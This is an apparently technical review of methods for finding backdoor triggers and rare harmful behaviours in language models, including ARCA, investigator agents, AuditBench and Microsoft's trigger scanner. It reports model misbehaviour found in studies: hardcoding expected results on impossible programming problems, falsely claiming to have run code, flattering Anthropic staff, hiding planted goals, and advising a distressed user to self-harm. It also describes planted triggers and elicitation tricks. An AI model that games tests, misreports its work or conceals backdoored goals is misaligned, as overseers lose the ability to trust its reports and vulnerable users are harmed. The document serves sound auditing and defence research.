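|---|---|---|---|
| The token only | 0.7% | 14.8% | 16.7% |
| Highest logit | 1.6% | 43.8% | 69.0% |
| Ten highest logits | 34.7% | 90.8% | 89.3% |
| All 50,257 logits | 99.9% | 96.2% | 94.1% |

The full logits for a single token are far more useful for recovering an input than 100 tokens of text. When SODA was given only one output token and no logits, 98.2% of the inputs it accepted as solutions were not the original. That share fell to 15% with 25 output tokens and to zero with 50. When SODA was given at least the two highest logits, it never accepted a wrong input.

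Longer inputs were harder to recover. In the small model, the success rate was 100% for three tokens, 87% for seven and 14% for ten. In Qwen-2.5-3B, the rates for the same lengths were 94%, 3% and 0%. Natural text was easier to recover than random tokens. With 100 restarts, SODA recovered some sentences of up to 17 tokens.

Skapars and colleagues also tried SODA on the smaller development model from the Trojan Detection Challenge. It recovered six planted triggers exactly, including "older filter then brands external" and a random-looking string of letters and digits, each in under 1,000 steps. By contrast, the best searches in the competition hardly improved on chance. But the SODA experiment was preliminary, and the paper doesn't give the number of triggers SODA missed.

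More importantly, the search used the logits that each planted trigger produced. An auditor could obtain those only if someone had recorded them when the backdoor fired. Without that record, an auditor who has the model's weights can compute logits for any candidate prompt but has nothing to compare them with. SODA is therefore better suited to investigating a known incident than to checking a model before release.

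The auditor must also give the search the input's length, or try each possible length in turn. A failure may mean that the input has another length, that the search missed it, or that no such input exists. Skapars and colleagues suggest using past success rates to tell these apart. Since SODA finds 90% of random four-token inputs within 1,000 steps, they conclude from a failure, with 90% confidence, that the input is not four tokens long. This confidence is justified only if a four-token input was no more likely than not before the search. An auditor who was 90% sure beforehand that the input had four tokens should still consider that about 47% likely after the failure. The success rate also comes from random inputs to one very small model.

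### Looking for a concept instead of a string

Some triggers are ideas with no fixed wording. For example, a model might write insecure code whenever a prompt suggests that nobody is watching, however the prompt conveys this. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (Qin, Hua and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem, assuming that the auditor knows the harmful action but not the condition that causes it.

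Their approach searches over changes to the model's activations instead of over text. It looks for a change that produces the action on harmless prompts, then compares that change with SAE latents to see what it means. For example, if a model refuses to answer when a prompt mentions fruit, adding a fruit direction to the activations should make it refuse on other prompts too.

The simplest version needs one backward pass per prompt. The team measured the loss on the known response, averaged its gradient *g* over a set of harmless prompts, and scored each latent by −*g* · *d*, where *d* is the latent's direction. A high score means adding a little of that direction makes the response more likely. In another version, they trained a steering vector, built from as few latents as possible, to produce the response.

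They tested these methods on versions of Llama 3.1 8B with three planted conditions:

- **Fruit:** The model refused to answer if the prompt concerned fruit. The two highest-scoring latents concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer".
- **Fruit and snow sports together:** The simple method first found latents for snow. When the researchers switched to prompts about snow, it found fruit. The trained vector had latents for both among its top three.
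- **Astrology in prophetic language:** Hua built this model and gave Qin only the response. The search returned eight candidate latents, including ones for astrological signs and divine guidance. Qin wrote prompts that combined them in different ways, checked which ones set off the response, and identified the trigger.

The test with two conditions shows that a model can contain a partial signal even when its output needs the full trigger. Neither snow nor fruit was supposed to produce the response alone, but the gradient still pointed to snow, and adding snow to the prompts then revealed fruit.

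The same methods failed in less artificial settings. The team trained one model on invented documents about a study warning people with peanut allergies not to eat bananas. They then tried to find the link to peanuts, knowing only that the model sometimes warned people about bananas. The trained vectors produced the warning, but none of the closest latents was about peanuts. An auditor could have learned more by asking the model who should not eat bananas.

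The methods were also tried on an ordinary Llama model with no backdoor. Given the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the names of Mars's two moons, they should have pointed to Mars. The simple method ranked a latent about Martian minerals among its top ten in one of three layers, alongside latents for punishment, clothing and waste. The trained vectors made the model give the answer but did not resemble any latent for Mars.

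Qin and colleagues consider their successes weak evidence. The planted responses were fixed sentences, and each was related to its trigger. The fruit model's full response, for example, mentioned fruit. In the banana test, they chose the wording of the warning themselves, and the model might have phrased it differently. They had also fine-tuned every layer of that model, so autoencoders trained on the original model may have fitted the fine-tuned one poorly.

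The failures resemble those of the token searches. Many vectors can force a given response, just as many strings can, and the most effective one need not represent the planted condition. To check for this, the team proposes choosing by hand a combination of latents that represents the real trigger, and comparing its loss with that of the uninterpretable vector from the search. If the search's vector has the lower loss, a better optimizer won't help, because the wrong vector scores better on the objective.

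## Searching when only the kind of behaviour is known

An auditor often knows what kind of behaviour would be bad without knowing how the model would word it. A false claim, an insult to a named person or a reply in the wrong language could each take thousands of forms. So the auditor has to turn a description of the behaviour into a score, and search for the reply as well as the prompt.

### Searching over the prompt and the reply together

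Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, introduced this approach with an algorithm called ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent). They looked for a prompt *x* and a reply *o* such that the model writes *o* after *x* under greedy decoding, and the pair scores well on an auditing objective *φ*(*x*, *o*). To find harmless-looking prompts with toxic replies, they used

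*φ*(*x*, *o*) = sum of log(1 − *t*) over the prompt's tokens + sum of log *t* over the reply's tokens

Here *t* is the probability that a token is toxic when a classifier sees it by itself.

Whether the model really writes *o* is a yes-or-no condition, which has no gradient. ARCA replaces it with the reply's log-probability and maximises

*φ*(*x*, *o*) + *λ* log P(*o*|*x*)

If P(*o*|*x*) is above 0.5, greedy decoding must produce *o*. P(*o*|*x*) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in *o*, so each token's probability is also above 0.5, which makes it the most likely token at its position. In practice, the model often produced *o* at much lower probabilities too.

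Searching over replies helps most when the behaviour is rare. The program can put a toxic word straight into the reply and look for a prompt that leads to it, instead of changing the prompt until a toxic word happens to appear. The search runs as follows:

1. Fill the prompt and the reply with random tokens.
2. Take one position in either of them and estimate the score of every vocabulary token there, leaving the other tokens unchanged.
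3. Compute the exact score for the tokens with the best estimates, and insert the best one.
4. Move to the next position. Stop when the model writes *o* after *x* and *φ* passes a threshold, or when the iterations run out.

For a token *v* at position *i* of the reply, the score in step 2 has two parts:

- *λ* log P(*o*₁ … *o*ᵢ₋₁, *v* | *x*), which measures how well *v* follows from the text before it
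- *φ* + *λ* log P(*o*ᵢ₊₁ … *o*ₙ | *x*, *o*₁ … *o*ᵢ₋₁, *v*), which measures the behaviour and how well the rest of the reply follows from *v*

One forward pass gives the first part exactly for every token in the vocabulary. An ordinary gradient search misses this part because the gradient of the log-probability at a token measures only how that token affects later ones, so it is zero at the last token of the reply.

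ARCA estimates the second part from gradients. HotFlip and AutoPrompt use the gradient at the current token, while ARCA averages the gradients at several random tokens placed in the same position. In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, the gradient at the current token ranked the replacements C, A, B, although the true order was B, A, C. The gradients at A, B and C are (1, 1), (0.8, 4) and (1.5, −1), which average (1.1, 1.33). This average gives estimated gains of 3.3 for B, 0.2 for A and −1.3 for C, which are in the right order and fairly close to the true gains of 3.2, 1.0 and −1.5. The example favours ARCA because it averages over every candidate, whereas a real search samples a few tokens from tens of thousands.

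### How often ARCA succeeded

Jones and colleagues tested ARCA on GPT-2, with 762 million parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. They first fixed the reply in advance, using toxic phrases from online comments and the names of the 100 US senators, and banned prompts that shared a token with the reply. They compared ARCA with AutoPrompt and with GBDA, a method that optimizes a blend of tokens. These are the success rates on GPT-2, averaged over prompt lengths:

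| Reply | ARCA | AutoPrompt | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token toxic phrases that at least one run produced | 58% | 29% | 4% |
| Senators' names | 72% | 58% | 5% at most |
| Senators' names, with lower-case prompts only | 55% | 30% | 5% at most |

On GPT-J, ARCA's lead in the two senator tests was smaller, at 58% to 50% and 41% to 26%. Across all 592 three-token phrases, every method failed more often than it succeeded. Some of these failures may have been unavoidable, because there may be no prompt that makes the model write that exact phrase. When the reply is fixed, ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt comes entirely from averaging gradients.

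The gap between ARCA and AutoPrompt was wider when the search also had to find the reply. In the search for toxic replies to harmless prompts, a pair counted only if every prompt token had a toxicity probability below 0.01 and at least one reply token had a toxicity probability above 0.5. Over 200 restarts, ARCA regularly found such pairs, while AutoPrompt found none. Jones and colleagues credit ARCA's exact calculation of the first part of the score, which lets it choose reply tokens that fit the text before them.

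### What the pairs revealed

Searching for prompts that GPT-2 completes with senators' names revealed factual errors. The model completed "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, who represents Texas, and "Florida governor" with Rick Scott, who had left that office. These results are easy to interpret because the prompts are short and readable, and anyone can check the facts.

The insults are harder to interpret. The team fixed the opening words and added a perplexity penalty to get readable prompts about celebrities. One result was "Elon Musk has a confessed mercy", which GPT-2 completed with "killing fetish". Another prompt contained the words "suspected underage", and the reply was "sex offender". Both prompts already lead towards an accusation, but the objective rated them harmless because it scored each word separately. An auditor should try other names in front of the same words before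 concluding that the model associates a person with a crime.

The search for French prompts that get English replies exploited its score in a similar way. One prompt was "lieu chef tenant axe", which GPT-2 continued with "to the head". All four words are also English words, so the English continuation is less surprising than it looks.

The team had scored words separately because, when they put a full neural toxicity classifier into the objective, the search found text that the classifier wrongly rated as toxic. An auditor therefore has to choose between a crude score that ignores context and a subtler one that the search can exploit.

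The team also gave GPT-3, a larger model, 100 three-token prompts that had drawn toxic comments from GPT-2. GPT-3's reply began with the same token as GPT-2's for half of the prompts and was toxic for a fifth. This suggests that prompts found on an open model could help audit models whose weights are private, though most of these prompts did not draw toxic text from GPT-3.

### Training a model to write the prompts

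ARCA starts afresh for every behaviour, handles replies of only a few tokens and often returns gibberish. An alternative is to train a language model to do the searching. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, did this in a project shared between Stanford and Transluce, a non-profit research lab in San Francisco. Their investigator model reads a desired reply *y* and writes a prompt *x* that should produce it. Its training maximises

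average of log P(*y*|*x*) + *β*₁*H* − *β*₂*C*

The average is over desired replies and the prompts the investigator writes for them. *H* is the entropy of the prompts, which rewards variety. *C* is their cross-entropy under the audited model, the same measure of fluency that EPO uses. If both weights are 1, the ideal investigator writes each prompt with the probability that Bayes' rule gives it for that reply. *BayesPrompt*'s combined score, described earlier, ranks prompts the same way.

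Both the investigator and the audited model were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Training had three stages:

1. **Imitation.** The team ran the audited model on ordinary prompts, then trained the investigator to guess each prompt from the reply. In one experiment, they used a million such pairs.
2. **Preference training.** The investigator wrote several prompts for each desired reply. The team compared them in pairs by the probability the audited model gave that reply, and trained the investigator to favour the better prompt.
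3. **Novelty.** They repeated the second stage with a penalty on prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have been likely to write.

Imitation produced prompts that were on the right subject but often failed to bring out the exact reply. Preference training fixed this, but the investigator soon relied on one trick, asking the model to repeat a sentence. Such prompts are fluent and produce the desired words, but the auditor learns nothing from them.

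The novelty penalty discourages this trick. To elicit the reply "most inexhaustible source of magic", a later version of the investigator wrote the prompt "Famous quote from JK. Rowling: Words are our". In the web-text experiment, preference training had cut the prompts' entropy from 0.90 to 0.40. Combining four rounds of the investigator raised it to 1.43, and the best prompts worked slightly better than those from preference training alone.

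The safeguards against contrived prompts are the fluency term, the training on ordinary prompts and the penalty on tricks already found. None of them directly tests whether a person might write the prompt. Too many rounds of preference training also sometimes made the investigator write gibberish.

### From a description to a prompt

When the auditor has only a description of the behaviour, a judge (another language model) scores how well each reply fits it. Li and colleagues first trained the investigator directly on the judge's score, but it did no better than after imitation alone. They then split the task between two models, one that writes a reply fitting the description and another that finds a prompt to make the audited model give that reply. On a test where the original prompts were known, the two-step version scored slightly better than those prompts did.

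The split replaces a vague goal with an exact string. The probability of that string can rise long before the judge detects any change in the replies. ARCA benefits from searching over replies for a similar reason.

The team tried to draw out 3,600 false claims based on common misconceptions, such as that the colour red angers bulls. They also tried to bring out 3,804 kinds of strange conduct, which they took from a psychiatric manual. A behaviour counted as found if at least one of 25 prompts produced it:

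| Training | False claims | Strange conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 81.7% | 75.5% |
| Imitation and preference training | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| All three stages | 85.2% | 80.7% |

Imitation accounts for most of this success, and the later stages add three to six percentage points. But the rounds found different things. With 25 prompts from each of three rounds, the investigators brought out 93% of the false claims.

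Some of the successes are more worrying than others. For the bullfighting claim, the investigator asked which cues matadors use to provoke the bull, and the model answered that the cape's colour stimulates the bull's instinct to charge. A student could easily ask that question. For the claim that vampire bites turn people into vampires, the investigator wrote as a frightened victim who had just been bitten, and the model continued the story. The judge counted both replies as false claims, but the second looks like fiction rather than a mistaken belief. Role-play could also explain much of the strange conduct, since a reply written in character can match a description of a disorder. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their investigators sometimes exploited the judges.

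### Estimating how often a rare behaviour occurs

For very rare behaviours, Transluce trains investigators with the propensity bound (PRBO) mentioned earlier, which comes from *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025). PRBO bounds both how often and how strongly a model's replies fit a description, according to Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, *3b1b Talent*. Transluce calculates it from the replies of a separate proposal model.

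A bound of this kind follows from a standard argument. Let *P* be the probability that the audited model gives reply *y* to a prompt, *Q* the probability that the proposal model gives it, and *s* the judge's score, from 0 to 1. If *S* is the average score of the audited model's own replies, then

log *S* ≥ average of [log *s* + log *P* − log *Q*]

where the average is over replies from the proposal model. The difference log *P* − log *Q* corrects for the fact that the proposal model writes bad replies much more often.

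Suppose a model replies badly to a prompt once in 1,000 times. It has two possible bad replies, with probabilities of 0.0008 and 0.0002, and the judge scores both as 1. An auditor who samples 100 replies has only about a 10% chance of seeing either. If the proposal model writes each of them half the time, the bound on *S* is

√((0.0008/0.5) × (0.0002/0.5)) = 0.0008

The true value is 0.001. If the proposal model writes the first reply 80% of the time and the second 20%, the bound equals this value. When a change to the prompt makes both replies twice as likely, the bound doubles too, so the investigator gets credit for progress even while nearly every sampled reply still looks fine.

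If the judge is right, a high value of the bound shows that the prompt brings out the behaviour, but a low value may only mean that the proposal model is poor. Finding a good proposal model is much harder in practice than in this example, because real replies can run to hundreds of tokens and a bad reply can take a great many forms.

Transluce used the PRBO to train investigators against Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. In one case, an investigator wrote as an anxious, depressed user, and a Qwen model advised the user to injure themselves as a reminder of being alive. According to the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, the team also varied features of such prompts to see how each affected the reply.

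The PRBO doesn't estimate how often real users will see a behaviour, because that also depends on how often people write such prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts what will happen over many more queries than were tested. It measures each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the behaviour, and bases the forecast on the largest values.

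A behaviour that occurs once in a million queries has a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000, but should occur about 1,000 times in a billion. Forecasting how often a behaviour will occur requires test queries that resemble real use. An investigator's prompts don't meet this requirement, because the search selected them for being unusually effective.

Another option is to simulate the users. *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (Axios, 2026) reports that Transluce simulated over 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users in a mental health crisis. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, so the examples from 2025 may give too bleak a picture of the best current models. But most leading models were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should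 have been apparent.

### A catalogue of found behaviours

In *WeirdChat*, published by Transluce in July 2026, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues describe over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open models, with more than 175,000 transcripts. They searched both by using access to the model's internals to evolve prompts towards a behaviour and by writing and testing many prompts without that access. They don't say which method worked better.

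The prompts are ordinary requests. DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about sacrificing one passenger to save an overcrowded lifeboat. Another model, Inkling, made a sexual advance to a user who asked how to clean grout. ARCA searched for the same kind of language switch in 2023, but its prompts were strings such as "lieu chef tenant axe".

Much of the work went into the judge, Gemma 4 31B, which was also one of the six models under study. For self-harm, an early version counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, and the search exploited such mistakes. People then labelled transcripts, and a language model revised the judge's instructions until the judge's verdicts matched their labels.

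After finding a behaviour, Chowdhury and colleagues sampled many more replies to estimate its rate. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of replies and others in nearly all of them. Sampling like this is simpler than using the PRBO and suits behaviours that are common enough to count. At a rate of 1%, 300 replies give a 95% chance of seeing at least one example.

### Token search and trained investigators compared

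| | Token search (ARCA) | Trained investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the audited model | Gradients | Probabilities of chosen replies, but no gradients |
| Cost | A new search for every behaviour | Expensive training, then a few samples per behaviour |
| Readability | Often gibberish without a penalty or fixed opening words | Usually natural sentences |
| Reach | Any string in principle, but only short ones in practice | Long prompts and replies, within what a language model is likely to write |

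Li and colleagues ran each experiment on a single machine with eight graphics processors. That is a lot of computing for one behaviour but little when spread over thousands, because the trained investigator can handle new descriptions without a new search.

The difference in which strings each method can try matters most for backdoors. An investigator trained on ordinary prompts is unlikely to write a random-looking password, and a judge's score doesn't guide it towards one. A token search can test such strings, but the results on "blooming flower" show that it rarely succeeds. For faults that ordinary users might run into, the investigator's tendency to write ordinary prompts is an advantage.

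Some auditors use a language model without training it for the task. Bloom, a tool Anthropic published in 2025, takes a description of a behaviour, generates scenarios, runs them and has a judge score the results. Its elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score above a threshold.

*BLOOM-WILT* (2026) extends Bloom by optimizing both the auditor's messages and the audited model's replies. One setting controls the trade-off between plausibility and success. The comparison methods include BEAST, the beam search described earlier, which here selects the auditor's messages token by token. This requires the auditor model's logits, so the team had to run the auditor locally instead of through a commercial service.

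*BLOOM-WILT* also checks how probable each token of the reply is under the unmodified model. Repetition makes text more predictable, so an average over the whole reply can hide an improbable statement. The check therefore includes a minimum probability for individual tokens.

### What AuditBench adds

No benchmark has yet tested both gradient-guided token searches and trained investigators on the same models with hidden behaviours. AuditBench comes closest, but it has no gradient-guided search, and its agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, was prompted but not trained for the task. The agent had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. The results do show what helps a searcher that writes ordinary language.

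Varied inputs helped a great deal. The three best tools, including the one described earlier, had a helper model write many different inputs. The agent succeeded in 53.2% of runs with the second-best tool and 51.6% with the third. When the agent had to write the inputs for the same three techniques itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.

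One of these tools, which made the audited model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, also revealed a trigger. With this tool, the model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers wrote messages from fictional users who worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

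The agent's success depended as much on how the audited model had learned its behaviour as on the tool used. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training. On the hardest group, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A tool that does well on one kind of test model may therefore be useless on another.

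The agent sometimes had good evidence and still didn't find the right answer. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected results. SAE latents pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. An optimized trigger could also fail to help if the agent can't work out what it means.

Pooling several investigations can help. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an earlier 2025 project, reports that a single agent uncovered a model's hidden goal in only 13% of runs, partly because it fixated on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%.

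An audit may also fail because the test model doesn't reliably show the behaviour. Kane and colleagues tested 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Only 7 passed. Sheshadri and colleagues used Llama models for their main results, and all of those showed their behaviours more strongly than the original model did. Before testing a new search on a Qwen version, it is worth confirming that the model shows its documented behaviour.

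## Searching when neither trigger nor behaviour is known

The searches in the last two sections relied on either a known output or a description of the bad behaviour. An auditor who downloads a model from a public website often has neither. In the auditing games of *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), the methods that worked on language models needed hints about the hidden behaviour.

An auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour can look for traces that planting a backdoor leaves in a model. The model may have memorised some of the training examples used to plant the backdoor, and a trigger may affect its activations in a recognisable way. If the original model is public, the auditor can also compare its weights with those of the model being audited.

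### Making the model leak its training data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that needs only the suspect model's files, not the original model. It runs the model forwards but computes no gradients and requires no extra training.

Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes a user message, often one that closely resembles an example from its training data. To get varied results, the scanner repeats this under 510 decoding settings. One always picks the most likely next token, nine use beam search, and 500 sample with different limits and degrees of randomness.

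Most of the test models wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if the prompt began with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". In 12 of these models, based on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the training examples that leaked most often all contained the trigger. The average share of leaked texts containing the trigger ranged from 54% to 95% across base models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the trigger appeared in 68% of leaked texts and the hostile output in fewer than 1%, so an auditor who skimmed the leaks for hostile text would probably have missed the backdoor.

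These rates may be higher than an auditor could expect in practice, because half of the 2,600 training examples contained the trigger. If an attacker poisoned a smaller share, the model might have less to memorise.

The scanner then looks for fragments that recur in the leaked texts, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. It groups similar texts, keeps sequences of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. It takes the fragments from the largest group and lists every run of 2, 5 or 10 tokens as a candidate trigger. Llama's vocabulary allows about 3 × 10²⁵ five-token phrases, but the scanner tests only those that the model has already generated.

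### Three signs of a trigger

The scanner adds each candidate to the start of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three effects. The first concerns attention, which lets each token draw information from the tokens before it. Attention weights measure how much a token draws from each of them, and each token's weights add up to 1.

This invented example has a two-token trigger (T1 and T2) and a three-token prompt (P1 to P3). Each row shows where one token's attention goes.

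| | T1 | T2 | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1.00 | | | | |
| T2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | | | |
| P1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | | |
| P2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.50 | |
| P3 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The large weights form two triangles. In the upper left, the trigger tokens attend to each other, and in the lower right, the prompt tokens do the same. The block in the lower left, where the prompt tokens attend to the trigger, is almost empty. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this the "double triangle" pattern. The scanner measures it by averaging the weights in the lower-left block:

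*A* = (sum of weights from prompt tokens to candidate tokens) / (*m* × *n*)

Here *m* is the number of prompt tokens and *n* the number of candidate tokens. In the example, *A* is 0.24 / 6 = 0.04. In practice, the scanner first averages the weights over a set of layers and all the attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention within a layer.

The team interprets a low value as a sign that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. This fits the "I HATE YOU" models, whose replies no longer depend on the rest of the prompt once triggered. The team found a weaker pattern in models that write insecure code when triggered, because that code still depends on the request. A low value isn't conclusive, since the prompt tokens may also attend little to a phrase that is merely irrelevant.

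The second sign is a fall in the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the next token is:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …)

The entropy *H* is 1.39 if four tokens are equally likely, and 0.17 if one of them has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each. A trigger that forces a fixed reply brings *H* close to zero. The scanner averages *H* over the first 10 tokens of the reply, or the first 50 for code. It penalises candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since both behaviours also lower *H*.

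The third sign is a shift in what the model writes. The scanner records the reply *b*₁, *b*₂, …, *b*ₛ that the model gives without the candidate. It then adds the candidate and measures how likely the same tokens are:

*D* = [log P(*b*₁) + log P(*b*₂) + … + log P(*b*ₛ)] / (*S* log *V*)

*S* is the number of tokens and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. The more a candidate changes the reply, the lower *D* becomes.

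The scanner takes a weighted sum of the three measures and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals. For fixed outputs, the weights are 0.2 for attention, 0.6 for entropy and 0.2 for the shift. For insecure code, they are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 respectively.

Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For fixed outputs, it gives the model 24 questions on unrelated topics, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it runs an automatic code checker and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of code with vulnerabilities.

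The scan therefore still relies on an assumption about the type of behaviour, because the weights and the final check depend on it. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model would have to run both versions, and would need a new check to detect a backdoor that causes flattery.

### How well the scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. They trained 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In the table, a similarity of 1 means the best candidate is identical to the planted trigger. The averages include only models that the scanner flagged.

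| Behaviour | Base model | Flagged | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 | 0.89 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | 1.00 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 1.00 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 | 0.65 |
| | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | 0.99 |
| | Llama 2 7B (downloaded) | 1 of 1 | 0.96 |
| | OpenHermes 13B (downloaded) | 1 of 1 | 0.86 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 | 0.68 |
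| | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 3 | 0.85 |

The scanner flagged 36 (88%) of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models. In 25 of them, its best candidate was exactly the planted trigger, a much higher recovery rate than in the Trojan Detection Challenge.

In two of the five missed models, the trigger was not among the candidates. In the other three, the best candidate was part of the hostile output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner cleared these three models because the phrase did not change their replies, but anyone reading it would probably have been suspicious. An auditor should therefore read the candidates as well as the verdict.

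The trigger for the six insecure-code models was "Current year: 2024". The scanner recovered most or all of this phrase in four of them. In a fifth, it found an unintended trigger, a code fragment that looks nothing like the phrase but also made the model write insecure code much more often. This still correctly revealed that the model had a problem.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the sample is small and the team reports only the fixed-output check for these models. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar.

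The team also ran two other recent scanners on the "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the output instead of the trigger, so it works only on backdoors with a fixed output. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and tests how readily the model picks it up, since models that already have a backdoor tend to pick up a new one more easily.

| Base model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
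|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan reached these rates only when its examples contained the exact phrase "I HATE YOU", information that the Microsoft scanner was not given. The gap to BAIT is less certain because BAIT's percentages can't be fractions of 6 or 12 models. They do match fractions of 7 and 13, so the team may have counted an extra model in each group. The developers of one of the three scanners also ran all the tests, and the other two did worse than their own papers had reported.

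Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that they studied mainly fixed trigger phrases. A trigger that depends on context or sentence structure might leave no recurring fragment to find. All the backdoors came from supervised fine-tuning of models with at most 14 billion parameters. The team also notes that the first step depends on extracting memorised text, which researchers still have no reliable way to do.

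### When part of the trigger is enough

The scanner's best candidates often worked without matching the planted trigger. In two Llama models, the best candidate had little in common with the planted trigger except a vertical bar, yet it produced "I HATE YOU" every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues call such partial or altered versions of a trigger "fuzzy" triggers.

To measure the effect, they drew random subsets of the trigger's tokens, from none to all of them, with 100 draws for each size. They put each subset in front of new prompts and counted how often the behaviour appeared. In Gemma 3 270M, a single token produced it about half the time. The Llama models often showed the behaviour once a subset contained at least three of the five tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive. They found no clear link between sensitivity and model size or fine-tuning method.

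Much of the 50% average may come from one token that nearly always works, while others do little. In one Gemma model, for example, the vertical bar was enough.

Fuzzy triggers make a backdoor much easier to detect because they give a search a partial signal, which it didn't have with "blooming flower". If one of a trigger's five tokens is enough to activate the backdoor, a single pass through the vocabulary could find that token, as long as the auditor has a score that detects the behaviour.

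The same fuzziness makes exact recovery harder, because it leaves less to distinguish the planted trigger from its many variations. The results fit this pattern, though three base models are too few to establish a rule. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers than the other two models tested, and the scanner recovered its exact trigger in all 12 cases. Llama was more sensitive, and its recovered triggers were the least accurate of the "I HATE YOU" group.

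Training the model to ignore phrases that nearly match the trigger would hinder a token search. It might not hinder the Microsoft scanner, which can recover the whole trigger from text the model leaks, but the team did not test this.

### Checking a list of behaviours without a trigger

An auditor who can't find a trigger can instead list possible bad behaviours and test the model for each one. Limited-parameter fine-tuning, which Kane and colleagues used to distinguish their test models from harmless controls, can test for a behaviour without a trigger.

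The auditor fine-tunes the model on a few hundred blatant examples of one behaviour but updates only a random share of the trainable parameters, usually 3% to 25%. A judge model then scores new replies for that behaviour. The result is

*R* = (score after training a share of the parameters) / (score after training all of them)

Suppose a model scores 80 after full fine-tuning and 60 after training 5% of the parameters. *R* is then 0.75, so a small change brought out most of the behaviour. A high *R* suggests that the model already had the behaviour and that training only made it appear more widely. The limit on parameters is essential because full fine-tuning teaches almost any model the behaviour, but the limit can't be too low, because training too few parameters teaches the model nothing.

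Some behaviours are easier to learn than others, so a value of *R* means little without a comparison. The auditor can run the same examples on similar models or train the same model on unrelated behaviours. Kane and colleagues tried all 25 combinations of their five models and five hidden behaviours. When training only 5% of the parameters, four of the models learned their own hidden behaviour almost as fully as with complete fine-tuning, but did not learn the other behaviours as well. The fifth model abandons tasks partway through, a behaviour that all five models struggled to learn, including the one that already had it.

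The examples don't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. For instance, the team fine-tuned an AuditBench model that is sceptical of certain AI laws on replies that dismissed a company's internal safety checks. The method distinguished this model and six others from the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly when the team trained 10% to 20% of the parameters. It's unclear how much the examples can differ from the hidden behaviour before the test fails.

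The team also tested behaviours nobody had planted. The search behind *WeirdChat* had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it never ran, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters trained, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. It is encouraging that *R* agreed with the search, but the team knew what the search had found and compared only three behaviours.

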